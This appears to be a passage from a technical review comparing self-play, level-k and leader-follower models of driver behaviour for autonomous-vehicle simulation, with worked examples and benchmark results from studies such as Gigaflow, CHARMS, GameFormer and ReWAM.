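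The traffic is varied even though a single policy drives every agent. Each agent draws its own reward weights, which set how heavily it is penalized for collisions, running red lights, hard braking and so on. The policy receives its own agent's weights as an input but not the other agents' weights, so it has to handle cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which is which. The simulator also makes a few agents temporarily blind to other vehicles and makes others brake for no reason.

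Merging was one of the skills that required very long training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set up a highway where an obstruction forces several lanes into one. After a billion training steps, only the cars on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, or about 90 million km of driving, they all merged reliably.

The team then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had built. It had never seen human driving data.

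| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Gigaflow policy | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

In a long simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. However, every car in the simulation was a copy of the policy with reward weights set to prioritize safety, the speed limit was 72 km/h, and the team had removed the random disturbances used in training. The 3 million km figure therefore measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself in good conditions. By contrast, the self-play agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crashed about once every 30 minutes.

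### Drivers that know only their copies

Self-play can overfit, just as training against a single level does. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play drivers with fixed rewards for up to 100 billion steps. The drivers caused almost no collisions among their own copies but at least ten times as many among cars that follow IDM, and the collision rate with IDM cars did not fall steadily as training continued.

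On 1,000 difficult scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, these drivers scored 59 out of 100 among copies of themselves, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among cars that replayed the human recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues consider randomised rewards, as in Gigaflow, a good remedy, but they note that this requires a very large amount of training.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They also randomised rewards, but their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their better-studied model trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Their networks scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored above 90. The better-studied model collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow. It lost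 points mainly by ignoring stop signs, breaking the benchmark's red-light rule and straying from its route. It sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

### Which car goes first

In the two-car game from the first section, self-play settles at the equilibrium that the level-k loop kept jumping past. Suppose both cars follow one policy that goes with probability p, and training gradually moves p toward whichever action earns more. Going earns −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p, and yielding earns p. The difference is 3 − 14p, so p rises when it is below 3/14, falls when it is above, and settles at the equilibrium of 3/14.

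The result is stable but poor. Both cars go and crash in (3/14)² = 4.6% of meetings, and both wait in 62%. The policy does better if its input shows which car is on the main road, because it can then learn that one position goes and the other yields. But "side road first" and "main road first" are both equilibria, and the reward favours neither, so self-play may settle on the opposite of the human rule. The level-k loop avoids this when the engineer writes the right of way into the level-0 driver.

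The Tartu drivers show this problem. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the drivers, the yielding changed in only one encounter. The researchers had not penalised crossing a stop line, because they wanted a car to stop there only if it had to yield. The drivers had to settle priority among themselves, and their solution works only with others who share it.

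At crosswalks, the same drivers stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. They did better on rules that followed from the geometry of the road. In 128 scenes where a car had to change lanes before turning, it turned from the wrong lane only once.

### Whether self-play drivers resemble people

The self-driving company Waymo runs a contest that measures realism by scoring how closely simulated road users match recorded ones in speed, acceleration, distance to others and similar respects. Gigaflow scored 0.62 on the 2023 version, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings, 0.66 for the best imitation model and 0.50 for a model in which nobody moves. Gigaflow was good at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but its choice of speed was far from human, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for the recordings.

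In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in speed arises because reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards. This makes a self-play driver hurry, while people are usually content to arrive on time. With a simple reward for reaching its goal safely, the driver finished a scene in 38 steps on average. It also swerved around other cars and squeezed through narrow gaps.

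Cornelisse and colleagues corrected this with 30 minutes of recorded driving. They first trained a small network to imitate the recorded drivers and froze it. They then ran self-play as usual, with a penalty whenever the learner's action probabilities moved away from the frozen network's. The average scene took 64 steps instead of 38, and realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

Human data also made their drivers safer among cars that replayed human recordings. The pure self-play driver caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for drivers trained with 30 minutes of human data and 0.6% for those trained with three hours. An imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset had a higher realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Drivers trained with a little human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes. Replayed cars cannot react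 to the driver being tested, so some of these collisions might not happen among real people. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the same strategy with a much larger imitation model as the anchor.

### Leaders and followers on top of learned motion

A third approach is a Stackelberg game, like the one in Li and colleagues' tests, in which a leader chooses first. Level-k and self-play drivers all decide at the same moment. In the two-car game, the leader goes because it predicts that the follower will see this and yield, so the cars neither crash nor both wait.

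Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a traffic simulator on this principle in *Beyond Self-Play* (2026). At each step the cars decide one after another, and each sees the decisions of those before it. A decision consists of a coarse command, such as yielding or keeping going, and a target point on the road. A second network, based on a motion-prediction model called Wayformer, turns the commands into steering and acceleration. They tested the system with nearly 300 vehicles on simulated streets in California.

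| | Ordered decisions, learned motion | Ordered decisions, rule-based motion | Wayformer alone | MotionLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Hard accelerations per km | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.46 | 5.84 |

Wayformer and MotionLM predict motion from recorded behaviour and do not plan around other drivers' responses. Adding ordered decisions to Wayformer halved its collisions without slowing traffic, which is the study's best evidence that strategic reasoning helps.

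Zhang and colleagues treat the second column as their self-play baseline because its design follows Gigaflow, though it is not the policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained. Its cars also decide in order, so the comparison shows the benefit of learned motion but gives little evidence on whether ordered decisions work better than self-play.

In a simulator, the program can supply an agreed order. Two human drivers at a merge have to work out who is the leader, and this is often the whole difficulty. Zhang and colleagues leave basing the decisions on human driving data to future work, so their results do not show that people reason this way.

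### The case for each approach

Level-k training takes little compute, and the engineer controls the driving conventions through the level-0 rule. The method suits a narrow scene such as one merge, where an engineer can write a sensible rule and a varied set of drivers matters more than near-perfect safety. Its weakness is that all the higher levels depend on the level-0 rule, including any mistakes in it.

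*TerraZero* (2026) makes the usual argument for self-play, that the traffic becomes more competent as the learner improves, so nobody has to design the harder stages. The results are mixed. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that also controlled up to ten surrounding cars had twice as many training updates as one that controlled only the ego car, but did about as well on average.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers only among replayed human recordings, which, like the lower levels in level-k training, do not learn. Among such recordings, these drivers caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any of the self-play drivers. When they met copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2%. Self-play drivers, whose training partners also learn, collided with their copies in 0.2% of scenes when trained with 30 minutes of human data.

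Self-play with randomised rewards now also produces varied drivers, which used to be a main reason for training separate levels. The hierarchy still lets the engineer choose who goes first, but half an hour of recordings may provide that convention along with many other human habits. Where no recordings exist, as with Musavi's unmanned aircraft in shared airspace, a hand-written level-0 rule is still a practical way to set the conventions.

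None of these studies compares level-k and self-play drivers on the same road with the same amount of training. Gigaflow's advantage over the level-k systems may therefore come mostly from its trillion training steps, and nobody has yet trained a hierarchy of levels at that scale.

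## Intersections and roundabouts: inferring the other driver's level

A driver at an intersection without traffic lights has to judge whether each of the other cars will yield. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites US government figures showing that almost 40% of traffic accidents involve an intersection, and that almost 70% of the deaths in those accidents happen where there are no traffic lights.

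The Michigan and Bilkent researchers who built the highway simulator also designed controllers for intersections and roundabouts that estimate the other driver's level as the cars interact. The controller tracks how the other car moves, estimates which level fits best, and plans its response. Köprülü and Yıldız's switching driver, by contrast, chooses its own level without estimating anyone else's. Nan Li, Ilya Kolmanovsky, Anouck Girard and Yildiray Yildiz published the first such controller in 2018, for two cars at a four-way intersection. A version for roundabouts followed that year, and one for many cars in 2019.

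### Planning one second ahead

These controllers make a new plan for the car every quarter of a second. They do not use reinforcement learning, because urban intersections produce so many more possible situations than a highway that the training would take too much computation.

In the 2019 version, a plan covers four steps, or one second. At each step the car can keep its speed, accelerate or brake gently (2.5 m/s²), brake hard (5 m/s²), or turn left or right, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 possible plans. The car scores them all, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the new positions.

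A plan loses 1,000 points for each step in which the car collides with another, meaning that tight rectangles drawn around the two cars overlap. It loses 500 for leaving the road, 100 for coming too close to another car and 50 for straying into the wrong lane. It loses 5 points for each metre between the car and its target lane and gains 1 point for each m/s of speed. Each step counts for 20% less than the one before.

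The cars drive at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h), so a second at full speed earns only about 56 points more than standing still. A collision loses at least 512 points, even at the last step. The car will therefore not accept a predicted collision to travel faster, and most of the danger comes from mispredicting the other car.

The predictions come from level-k reasoning, starting from a level-0 driver who picks the best plan while treating all other cars as stationary obstacles. To predict a level-2 opponent, the car finds the opponent's level-0 plan, its own level-1 response, and the opponent's level-2 response to that. It then searches for its own best plan. Each of these four searches scores 1,296 plans, so with two cars the total is 5,184 plans every quarter of a second.

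### Why the levels alternate

Suppose two cars approach a crossing from different roads. A level-0 driver plans as if the other car had stopped short of the crossing, so it drives on, like an aggressive driver who assumes that everybody else will yield. The higher levels then alternate as in the two-car game, with level-1 waiting and level-2 going. If the level-0 driver always yielded instead, level-1 would go and level-2 would wait.

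Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of four-way intersections, T-junctions and roundabouts. Level-1 and level-2 cars generally resolved their conflicts with each other, but groups of level-1 cars sometimes waited for one another forever, and groups of level-2 cars sometimes crashed. In 2,000 random episodes for each setting, level-2 cars among other level-2 cars had the lowest success rate. Success rates fell as the number of cars rose and were highest at roundabouts.

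Level-0 and level-2 drivers behave so similarly that a controller needs only one of them. Tian and colleagues keep levels 1 and 2, because laboratory studies suggest that people most often reason at these levels. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) keeps levels 0 and 1, which also saves a round of computation. Either way, the controller has one cautious model and one aggressive model, so it estimates whether the other driver will yield but learns little about how many steps that driver reasons.

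### Updating the belief after each move

The controller keeps a belief, the probability p that the other driver is level-2. After each step, it compares the other car's action with what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done. If both would have done the same, for example because the cars are far apart, p stays as it is. Otherwise p moves toward the level that came closer. The rule for roundabouts comes from Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*:

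- If level-2 came closer, the new p is 0.4 × (old p) + 0.6.
- If level-1 came closer, the new p is 0.4 × (old p).

Suppose the controller puts the probability p that the other driver is level-2 at 0.5, and a level-1 driver would now brake while a level-2 driver would accelerate. The other car accelerates, so p rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it accelerates again in a similar situation, p rises to 0.92. The controller treats the driver as level-2 whenever p is at least 0.5, so it yields. If the other car then brakes, p drops to 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.37, and the controller goes first.

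With these numbers, only the other car's latest informative move affects the decision, because one such move always puts p at 0.6 or higher, or at 0.4 or lower. This lets the controller correct itself quickly. In one trial, a person driving the other car with a keyboard raced for the roundabout, and the controller slowed down. When the person got too close and braked, the controller reclassified them as level-1 and went first. But one moment of hesitation can also make an aggressive driver look cautious.

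In the 2019 version, earlier moves affect the estimate for slightly longer. This version raises the probability of the closer level in the same way, leaves the other probability unchanged, and rescales both to sum to 1. One acceleration then moves p from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. If p is 1, it takes two contrary moves to bring it below 0.5.

Both versions plan against the likelier level as if it were certain. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe a version that instead scores each plan against levels 0, 1 and 2 and averages the scores, weighted by its belief in each level. This can change the decision when the controller is unsure. In the two-car game, if the other car has a 40% chance of going, a controller that plans against the likelier level goes, while one that averages yields, because a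 crash is far worse than a wait.

### Results against known and unknown drivers

In the roundabout study, Tian and colleagues first ran their controller against level-1 and level-2 drivers without specifying which type it faced. It succeeded in 93.4% of 1,000 runs, meaning that both cars reached their exits without colliding, leaving the road, crossing into opposing traffic or getting stuck. The other runs failed even though the controller had a model of both types of driver.

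Seven people then drove the other car ten times each, and 62 of the 70 runs (88.6%) succeeded. Tian and colleagues suggest that the people may have driven more aggressively than they would on a real road, where a crash has consequences. The difference could also be chance, since this result from 70 runs is compatible with a true success rate between about 79% and 94%.

Sankar and Han use the belief in a different way, to set how much room the car leaves. The safety margin around another car has a fixed part, for errors in the vehicle model, and a part for the unknown driver, which they multiply by the probability that the driver is level-0. If the fixed part were 1 metre and the other 2 metres, a probability of 25% would give a margin of 1.5 metres. The controller begins by assuming that everybody is level-0, so it starts out cautious and relaxes when a driver turns out to be level-1. They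 tested it on a highway lane change:

| Strategy | Collisions (%) | Lane changes completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety margin for uncertainty | 21 | 78 |
| Margin that depends on the belief | 2 | 93 |
| Full margin for every car | 1 | 75 |

The adjustable margin allowed many more lane changes but added one collision per hundred runs. All the other drivers in this test were level-1, so reducing the margin was always the right decision, and the test does not measure how often the controller would mistake an aggressive driver for a cautious one. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), also at Michigan, combine an estimate of the other driver's level with explicit limits on the probability of breaking a safety rule.

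### A network of intersections for testing controllers

The modelled drivers can also serve as traffic for testing other software. A simulator has to run thousands of episodes, and planning for dozens of cars at every step would be too slow, so Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the planner's decisions.

A network trained by plain copying learns only from situations that the planner gets into, so a small mistake can take the car somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. In one simulation, a car trained this way failed to steer around the central island of a roundabout. Tian and colleagues therefore used a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which lets the half-trained network drive, records what the planner would have done in each situation the network reaches, and trains the network on those corrections. The final network matched the planner in 97.8% of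 the test cases.

Four-way intersections, T-junctions and roundabouts then act as building blocks for larger road systems. One example has 15 intersections and 30 cars, half of them level-1 and half level-2. For their tests, Tian and colleagues modelled a part of Los Angeles with four intersections and about 560 metres of road. They compared two controllers in traffic made up of level-1 cars, level-2 cars, or an even mixture, with 2,000 episodes per setting:

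- The adaptive controller estimates each driver's level, as described above.
- The rule-based controller follows a fixed path. If a car whose path crosses its own comes within 14 metres, it chooses the acceleration that keeps it furthest away. Otherwise it speeds up.

The adaptive controller did better. Its collisions and deadlocks were least frequent among level-1 cars and most frequent among level-2 cars, but they varied less with the type of traffic than those of drivers with a fixed level. Its estimated success rate per intersection was close to that of the best pairings, a level-1 driver among level-2 cars and a level-2 driver among level-1 cars. Inferring the other drivers' levels therefore seems to work almost as well as knowing them.

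This result overstates how well the adaptive controller would handle real drivers, though, because the other cars follow the same level-1 and level-2 models that the controller uses to predict them. Real drivers would not match those models as closely.

The rule-based controller collided less often in very dense traffic than in moderate traffic, but only because it kept yielding and got stuck. Tian and colleagues used the simulator to tune the controller's threshold, originally 14 metres, with a penalty of 10 for a collision, 5 for a deadlock and a smaller one for slow driving. Thresholds of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well among level-1 cars, which give way, and badly among level-2 cars. Thresholds between 7.5 and 11 metres were the worst in all traffic, because a car that is neither aggressive nor cautious collides with both kinds of driver. Thresholds of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all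 traffic, and higher ones made the car yield too much. The best range does not depend on the mixture of levels, so this recommendation is more robust than the highway tuning, which was based on a single mixture.

Tian and colleagues briefly compared their simulation with real traffic. They reproduced two recorded scenes from a T-junction using a level-2 car and one or two level-1 cars, and compared average speeds with those in 56 recorded scenes. The simulated cars were slower, partly because of their 5 m/s limit, but simulated and real cars slowed similarly as traffic increased. Two matching scenes are too few to show that real drivers fall into these two types.

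### Pedestrians who step into the road

Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Cognitive Level-k Meta-Learning for Safe and Pedestrian-Aware Autonomous Driving*, applied level-k reasoning to jaywalking. They used meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt to a new situation after very little experience. In the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of the car. There are three types of level-0 pedestrian. One walks at 5 km/h, one walks at 3 km/h, and one randomly speeds up, keeps its pace or moves backward.

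Lei and Zhu train a level-1 car with ordinary reinforcement learning and, during training, store the adjustments (gradients) that would improve its policy against each type of pedestrian. While driving, the car estimates the pedestrian's type every few steps, samples stored adjustments in proportion to the estimated probability of each type, and uses them to change its policy slightly. The adapting car had fewer collisions and reached its destination sooner than a car with the same training that did not adapt.

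In the experiments, however, Lei and Zhu gave the car the pedestrian's true type, so the results show how much adaptation could help if the estimate were always right. The three types are different ways of walking at level-0, so the car adapted to walking styles rather than levels of reasoning.

In a second experiment, Lei and Zhu trained a level-1 pedestrian against a simple level-0 car, and this pedestrian changed its pace depending on how the car drove. The level-1 car did much worse against it than against level-0 pedestrians. After 1,000 more episodes of training, the resulting level-2 car did significantly better, but the improvement came from ordinary level-k training, not from adapting during a single encounter.

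### Many cars at once

Tracking beliefs about the levels of several cars takes a lot of computation. If nine other cars could each be level-0, 1 or 2, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and a controller that averages over all of them has to score its plans against each one.

One remedy is to plan only against each car's most likely level and leave most of the computation to networks trained in advance, as the 2019 controller does. Li, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Uncontrolled intersections decision-making method for intelligent driving vehicles based on Level-K*, first classify the drivers' levels and then select the cars that matter enough to include in the game.

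Li, Yao and colleagues replace levels with a leader and a follower in each pair of cars, chosen by rules such as "first to arrive" and "the car on the right goes first". Each car considers the others one pair at a time, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of cars. If all the cars stop, they edge forward at random until one of them goes. With ten cars, more than 90% of runs at three-way and four-way intersections ended without a crash or deadlock, as did 84% at five-way intersections.

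Level-k planning also now takes less computation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, discard unsafe actions before scoring them and reduce the growth in computation from exponential to linear in the number of cars. Their cars crossed symmetric intersections without collisions. The related doctoral thesis, *Safety-critical decision making and coordination for autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic* (Lin, 2026), starts the hierarchy from a cautious, safe level-0 plan, the opposite of the stationary-obstacle rule. This work is mainly about coordinating automated cars, which is easier than predicting what a person will do.

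### Drivers who fit neither level

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the controller always picks the closest level, even if no level fits. Suppose a level-1 driver would brake hard and a level-2 driver would accelerate, but the other car simply keeps its speed. Keeping its speed is closer to accelerating, so after three such moves p, the probability that the other driver is level-2, has risen from 0.5 to 0.97, even though neither level predicted any of the moves.

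A simulation by Li, Yao and colleagues shows a subtler mistake. Three cars reach an intersection together, and the red car gives way to the green one, as the rules require. The blue car estimates other drivers' levels but has no information about right-of-way rules. It takes the red car's wait as a sign of a cautious level-1 driver and cuts in front, although the red car should have gone first. The red car waits again, so there is no crash, but if it had insisted on its right of way, it might have hit the blue car.

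Because the belief changes after every informative move, a misreading can be short-lived, as in the keyboard trial. But a car that has already entered the intersection may not have time to benefit from the correction.

Better driver models reduce the number of people who fit no level. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) replaces the single level-0 rule with a set of strategies that switch between behaviours as the situation changes. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) also estimates how rational a pedestrian is. The model treats a pedestrian who often makes poor choices as less rational, so it does not have to explain every odd move by a different level.

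The car can also prepare for being wrong about the other driver by making a contingency plan, which has a branch for each way that driver might behave. It chooses between the branches as it learns more. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive planners, which take predictions of other drivers as given, from active ones, which model how other drivers will respond to the car's own moves. By this definition the level-k controllers are passive, because they fix the other car's predicted actions before choosing their own.

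An active planner can also move to find out what the other driver will do, for example by edging forward. This takes a lot of computation, so the controller in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) probes only when that is useful and switches to a cautious planner as the cars get close. At an intersection without signals, it crossed first in 46.2% of simulations, compared with 48.5% for a planner that always probes and 2.6% for one that is always cautious. It needed 79.3% less computation than the planner that always probes. Crossing first measures assertiveness, so a high rate is good only if the other driver was willing to wait.

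## Level-k models trained on human driving data: CHARMS and ReWAM

The level-k drivers described so far got their behaviour from hand-written rewards, and researchers used recordings of real traffic mainly to check the result. Two newer systems learn from the recordings directly. CHARMS (2025) trains simulated highway drivers with rewards and then adjusts them toward human driving. ReWAM (September 2026) learns how drivers respond to one another by imitating recorded drivers, without a reward. It predicts from camera images how a scene will develop and plans the car's motion.

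### A reward that counts other drivers

*CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual training loop to train two levels of drivers on a simulated three-lane highway. Level-0 cars follow a fixed rule and ignore everyone else. A level-1 driver learns among them for a million steps, and level-2 drivers then learn among level-1 cars for half a million. Wang and colleagues stop at level 2 because Camerer and colleagues put the average number of reasoning steps at about 1.5.

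The level-1 reward is a weighted sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Safety is the time until the car would hit the one ahead, divided by 3 seconds and capped at 1. During a lane change, it averages the values for the cars ahead and behind in the new lane.
- Efficiency is the car's speed, scaled between a minimum and a maximum.
- Comfort is 1 if the driver repeats its previous action and 0 if not.

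Level-2 drivers also consider the car behind them and the car behind in the lane they are moving to. The car-following rule IDM gives the acceleration each of these cars would want, and the reward counts how much the driver's action raises or lowers it, up to 3 m/s² per car. The total is

R₂ = E × (own reward) + O × (effect on the two cars behind).

The weights E and O depend on the driver's social value orientation, a term from psychology for how people weigh their own gains against other people's. CHARMS has four types of driver. In the usual definitions, a competitive person gives other people's gains a negative weight, an egoistic person gives them no weight, a prosocial person values both sides' gains, and an altruistic person cares mainly about other people's.

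Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's own reward by 0.3, but would make the car behind in the new lane slow down by 2 m/s² and let the car behind in the old lane speed up by 0.5 m/s². The effect on others is then −1.5. An egoist with E = 1 and O = 0 gains 0.3 and changes lanes. A prosocial driver with E = O = 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 1.5 = −0.84 and stays. The effect on others can range from −6 to 6, so even with a moderate O it can outweigh the driver's own interests unless the weights on safety and efficiency are large.

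Each social type has a version that favours safety and one that favours efficiency, which makes eight level-2 styles, each with its own network. Level-2 drivers thus differ from level-1 drivers in two ways: they learned among cars that react, and most have different preferences. If a level-2 driver lets someone in, the cause could be deeper reasoning or kinder preferences. Comparing level-1 drivers with egoistic level-2 drivers that have the same weights would help show which is responsible, but Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

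### Tuning on recorded driving

After the reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained the level-2 networks further on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They kept scenes with three lanes and enough surrounding traffic, and converted each moment into probabilities for the simulator's five actions: keep speed, speed up, slow down, move left and move right. Because people often accelerate and change lane at once, they divided the probability between the two actions in proportion to how strong each movement was compared with its average. A driver who accelerates twice as hard as average while moving sideways at the average speed counts as 67% accelerating and 33% changing lane.

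Training moves each network's action probabilities toward these labels and penalizes changes from the weights it had after reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, all eight styles would move toward the same average HighD driver.

Before tuning, the network's outputs are estimates of long-run reward. Tuning partly fits them to how often people choose each action, so the finished driver is a compromise between a best response to level-1 traffic and an imitation of human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues kept their drivers close to human behaviour during self-play, so the drivers could still learn from the consequences of driving that way, whereas the CHARMS networks get no more driving practice after tuning.

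### Poisson shares for social styles

Wang and colleagues also use the tuned drivers as traffic for testing other software. They set the share of cars with each social style using the Poisson formula that Camerer and colleagues applied to steps of reasoning. With the styles ordered from competitive to altruistic and τ set to 1, the shares are 37.5% competitive, 37.5% egoistic, 18.75% prosocial and 6.25% altruistic. A second parameter, β, sets the split between the safe and efficient versions.

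Wang and colleagues describe this as assigning cognitive levels, but all the cars are level-2 and only their preferences vary. The formula was justified by the mental effort each further step of reasoning takes, and there is no similar reason for altruists to be a third as common as prosocial drivers. The method is still a convenient way to vary the traffic with two numbers, but nobody has estimated those numbers from real drivers.

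### How the CHARMS drivers performed

In the first test, each driver made 1,800 20-second drives among 20 cars that follow IDM. CHARMS used its efficient-egoistic style. Wang and colleagues left out the safety figures for the two rule-based drivers, whose rules already prevent most dangerous situations.

| Driver | Collision rate | Frequency of being under 3 s from a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Harsh acceleration rate |
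|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | – | – | 23.7 | 0.033 |
| Stackelberg game | – | – | 23.7 | 0.036 |
| Imitation only | 0.022 | 0.371 | 28.9 | 0.098 |
| Earlier level-k model, no human data | 0.023 | 0.487 | 32.2 | 0.024 |
| CHARMS | 0.004 | 0.068 | 29.4 | 0.007 |

If the collision rate is per drive, CHARMS crashed about 7 times and the other two learned drivers about 40 times each, a difference too large to be chance. This suggests that training on both rewards and recordings works better than training on either alone, as Cornelisse and colleagues also found. Concern for others probably doesn't explain the difference, since an egoistic driver has none. At 29.4 m/s, the 1,800 drives cover about 660 miles, so CHARMS still crashed about once every 90 miles.

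The comfort result is less certain. When Wang and colleagues tested all eight styles in the same traffic, the efficient-egoistic driver had a harsh acceleration rate of 0.186, compared with 0.007 in the first test. They do not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, CHARMS was the least comfortable driver in the table instead of the most comfortable.

The eight styles differed only modestly. Average speeds ranged from 27.4 m/s for the safe-altruistic driver to 30.9 m/s for the efficient-competitive one. The safe versions kept slightly longer gaps, but all the average gaps were between 29.5 and 31.9 metres.

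In another test, an IDM car drove through five kinds of traffic. In CHARMS traffic it had slightly more cars near it, varied its speed more, and was under 3 seconds from a collision 1.2% of the time, but never in the other four. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of richer interaction. But bad simulated drivers would produce the same result, and the IDM car had fewer harsh accelerations in CHARMS traffic than among imitation drivers or the earlier level-k drivers.

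To check realism, the CHARMS paper compared the simulated traffic with HighD on speeds while following another car and gaps during lane changes. CHARMS matched HighD best on both. But unlike the level-k drivers that Albaba and Yildiz compared with recordings, the CHARMS drivers had already trained on data from the same source. The measures also describe the traffic as a whole, and cars can have the right spread of speeds without responding to one another as people do.

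### GameFormer: levels inside one network

ReWAM's approach goes back to *GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023), a prediction model that replaced separately trained drivers with a single network that has one stage for each level. The level-0 stage uses the map and everyone's past movement to predict each road user's path. Each later stage predicts the paths again, also using the paths that the previous stage predicted for the other road users.

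Every stage learns from the same recordings, and its training error has two parts. The first measures how far the model's output is from what the person did. The second penalises a path for coming close to any path that another road user might take at the level below. Within a safety margin, the penalty at a distance of d metres is 1/(d + 1), which is 0.5 at one metre and 0.2 at four.

Huang and colleagues tested different numbers of levels on interactive scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset:

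| Highest level | Average error of the planned path (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.817 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 2.38 |

They suggest that level 4 had the fewest collisions because people reason only to a limited depth. But when the same design was used to predict the paths of two interacting road users, six levels worked best, and Huang and colleagues attributed the worse results at eight levels to unstable training and overfitting. If the best number of levels depends on the task, it probably reflects the network rather than how deeply drivers reason.

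In another test that matters for ReWAM, they kept the stages but removed the other road users' predicted paths from the input, so the network could refine its plan but not respond to anyone else's. The path error was then 0.921 metres and the collision rate 2.95%. Of the improvement over the level-0 version, refinement alone gave about a fifth for path error and about half for collisions. The rest depended on the others' predicted paths.

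### ReWAM: two networks that answer each other

ReWAM extends *DriveLaW* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a network with two billion parameters to continue driving videos. A much smaller network uses the video network's internal features to plan the car's path for the next four seconds. The plans improved as the large network trained on more driving video. On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark scored out of 100, the score rose from 85.9 with no driving video to 89.1 with 7.6 million samples.

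DriveLaW treats other cars as part of the scenery it predicts. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReWAM*, treat them as drivers who make decisions. They keep the video network fixed and train two planning networks, one for the ego car and one that all other road users share. The system works as follows:

1. The video network turns four recent front-camera frames and a navigation instruction into a representation of how the scene will develop.
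2. The ego network proposes a motion for the ego car, and the other network proposes one for each of up to ten road users within 80 metres. A motion consists of eight positions, half a second apart.
3. At the next level, both networks propose new motions for everyone. Each road user's new motion depends on the motions that all the others had at the level below, but not on its own.
4. Step 3 repeats up to the chosen level.

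All the motions at one level respond to a finished set of motions from the level below, so the system never has to solve for an equilibrium.

### Learning responses without a reward

Ma and colleagues don't use a reward function because it is hard to write one that covers real driving. Instead, they assume that each recorded driver was already responding in the best way to the others, so the networks only have to learn what each driver did given what the others were doing.

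They learn this by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a motion. If x₀ is the recorded motion, ε is noise, and r is a random number between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture

(1 − r) x₀ + r ε

and learns to predict the difference ε − x₀. Suppose the car moved 4 metres, the noise is 1 and r is 0.5. The network receives 2.5 and should answer 1 − 4 = −3. To produce a motion later, it starts from noise and moves against the predicted difference, so from a start of 1 it reaches 1 − (−3) = 4. Real motions contain many numbers and the steps are smaller, but the principle is the same.

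Assuming that each recorded driver's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's amounts to assuming that the traffic is in a Nash equilibrium. This may suit experienced drivers, who have met most situations before, but it conflicts with level-k reasoning, in which drivers can stop reasoning early.

ReWAM also trains every level to match the same recorded motions. In the two-car game from the first section, level-1 yields and level-2 goes, because each responds to different behaviour. If recordings show that the car on the main road goes and the other one waits, every ReWAM level will learn that pattern. This removes the alternation between levels that caused problems in earlier systems, but a level no longer describes a type of driver. A higher level is more like another attempt at the same prediction, with a better forecast of what the other cars will do.

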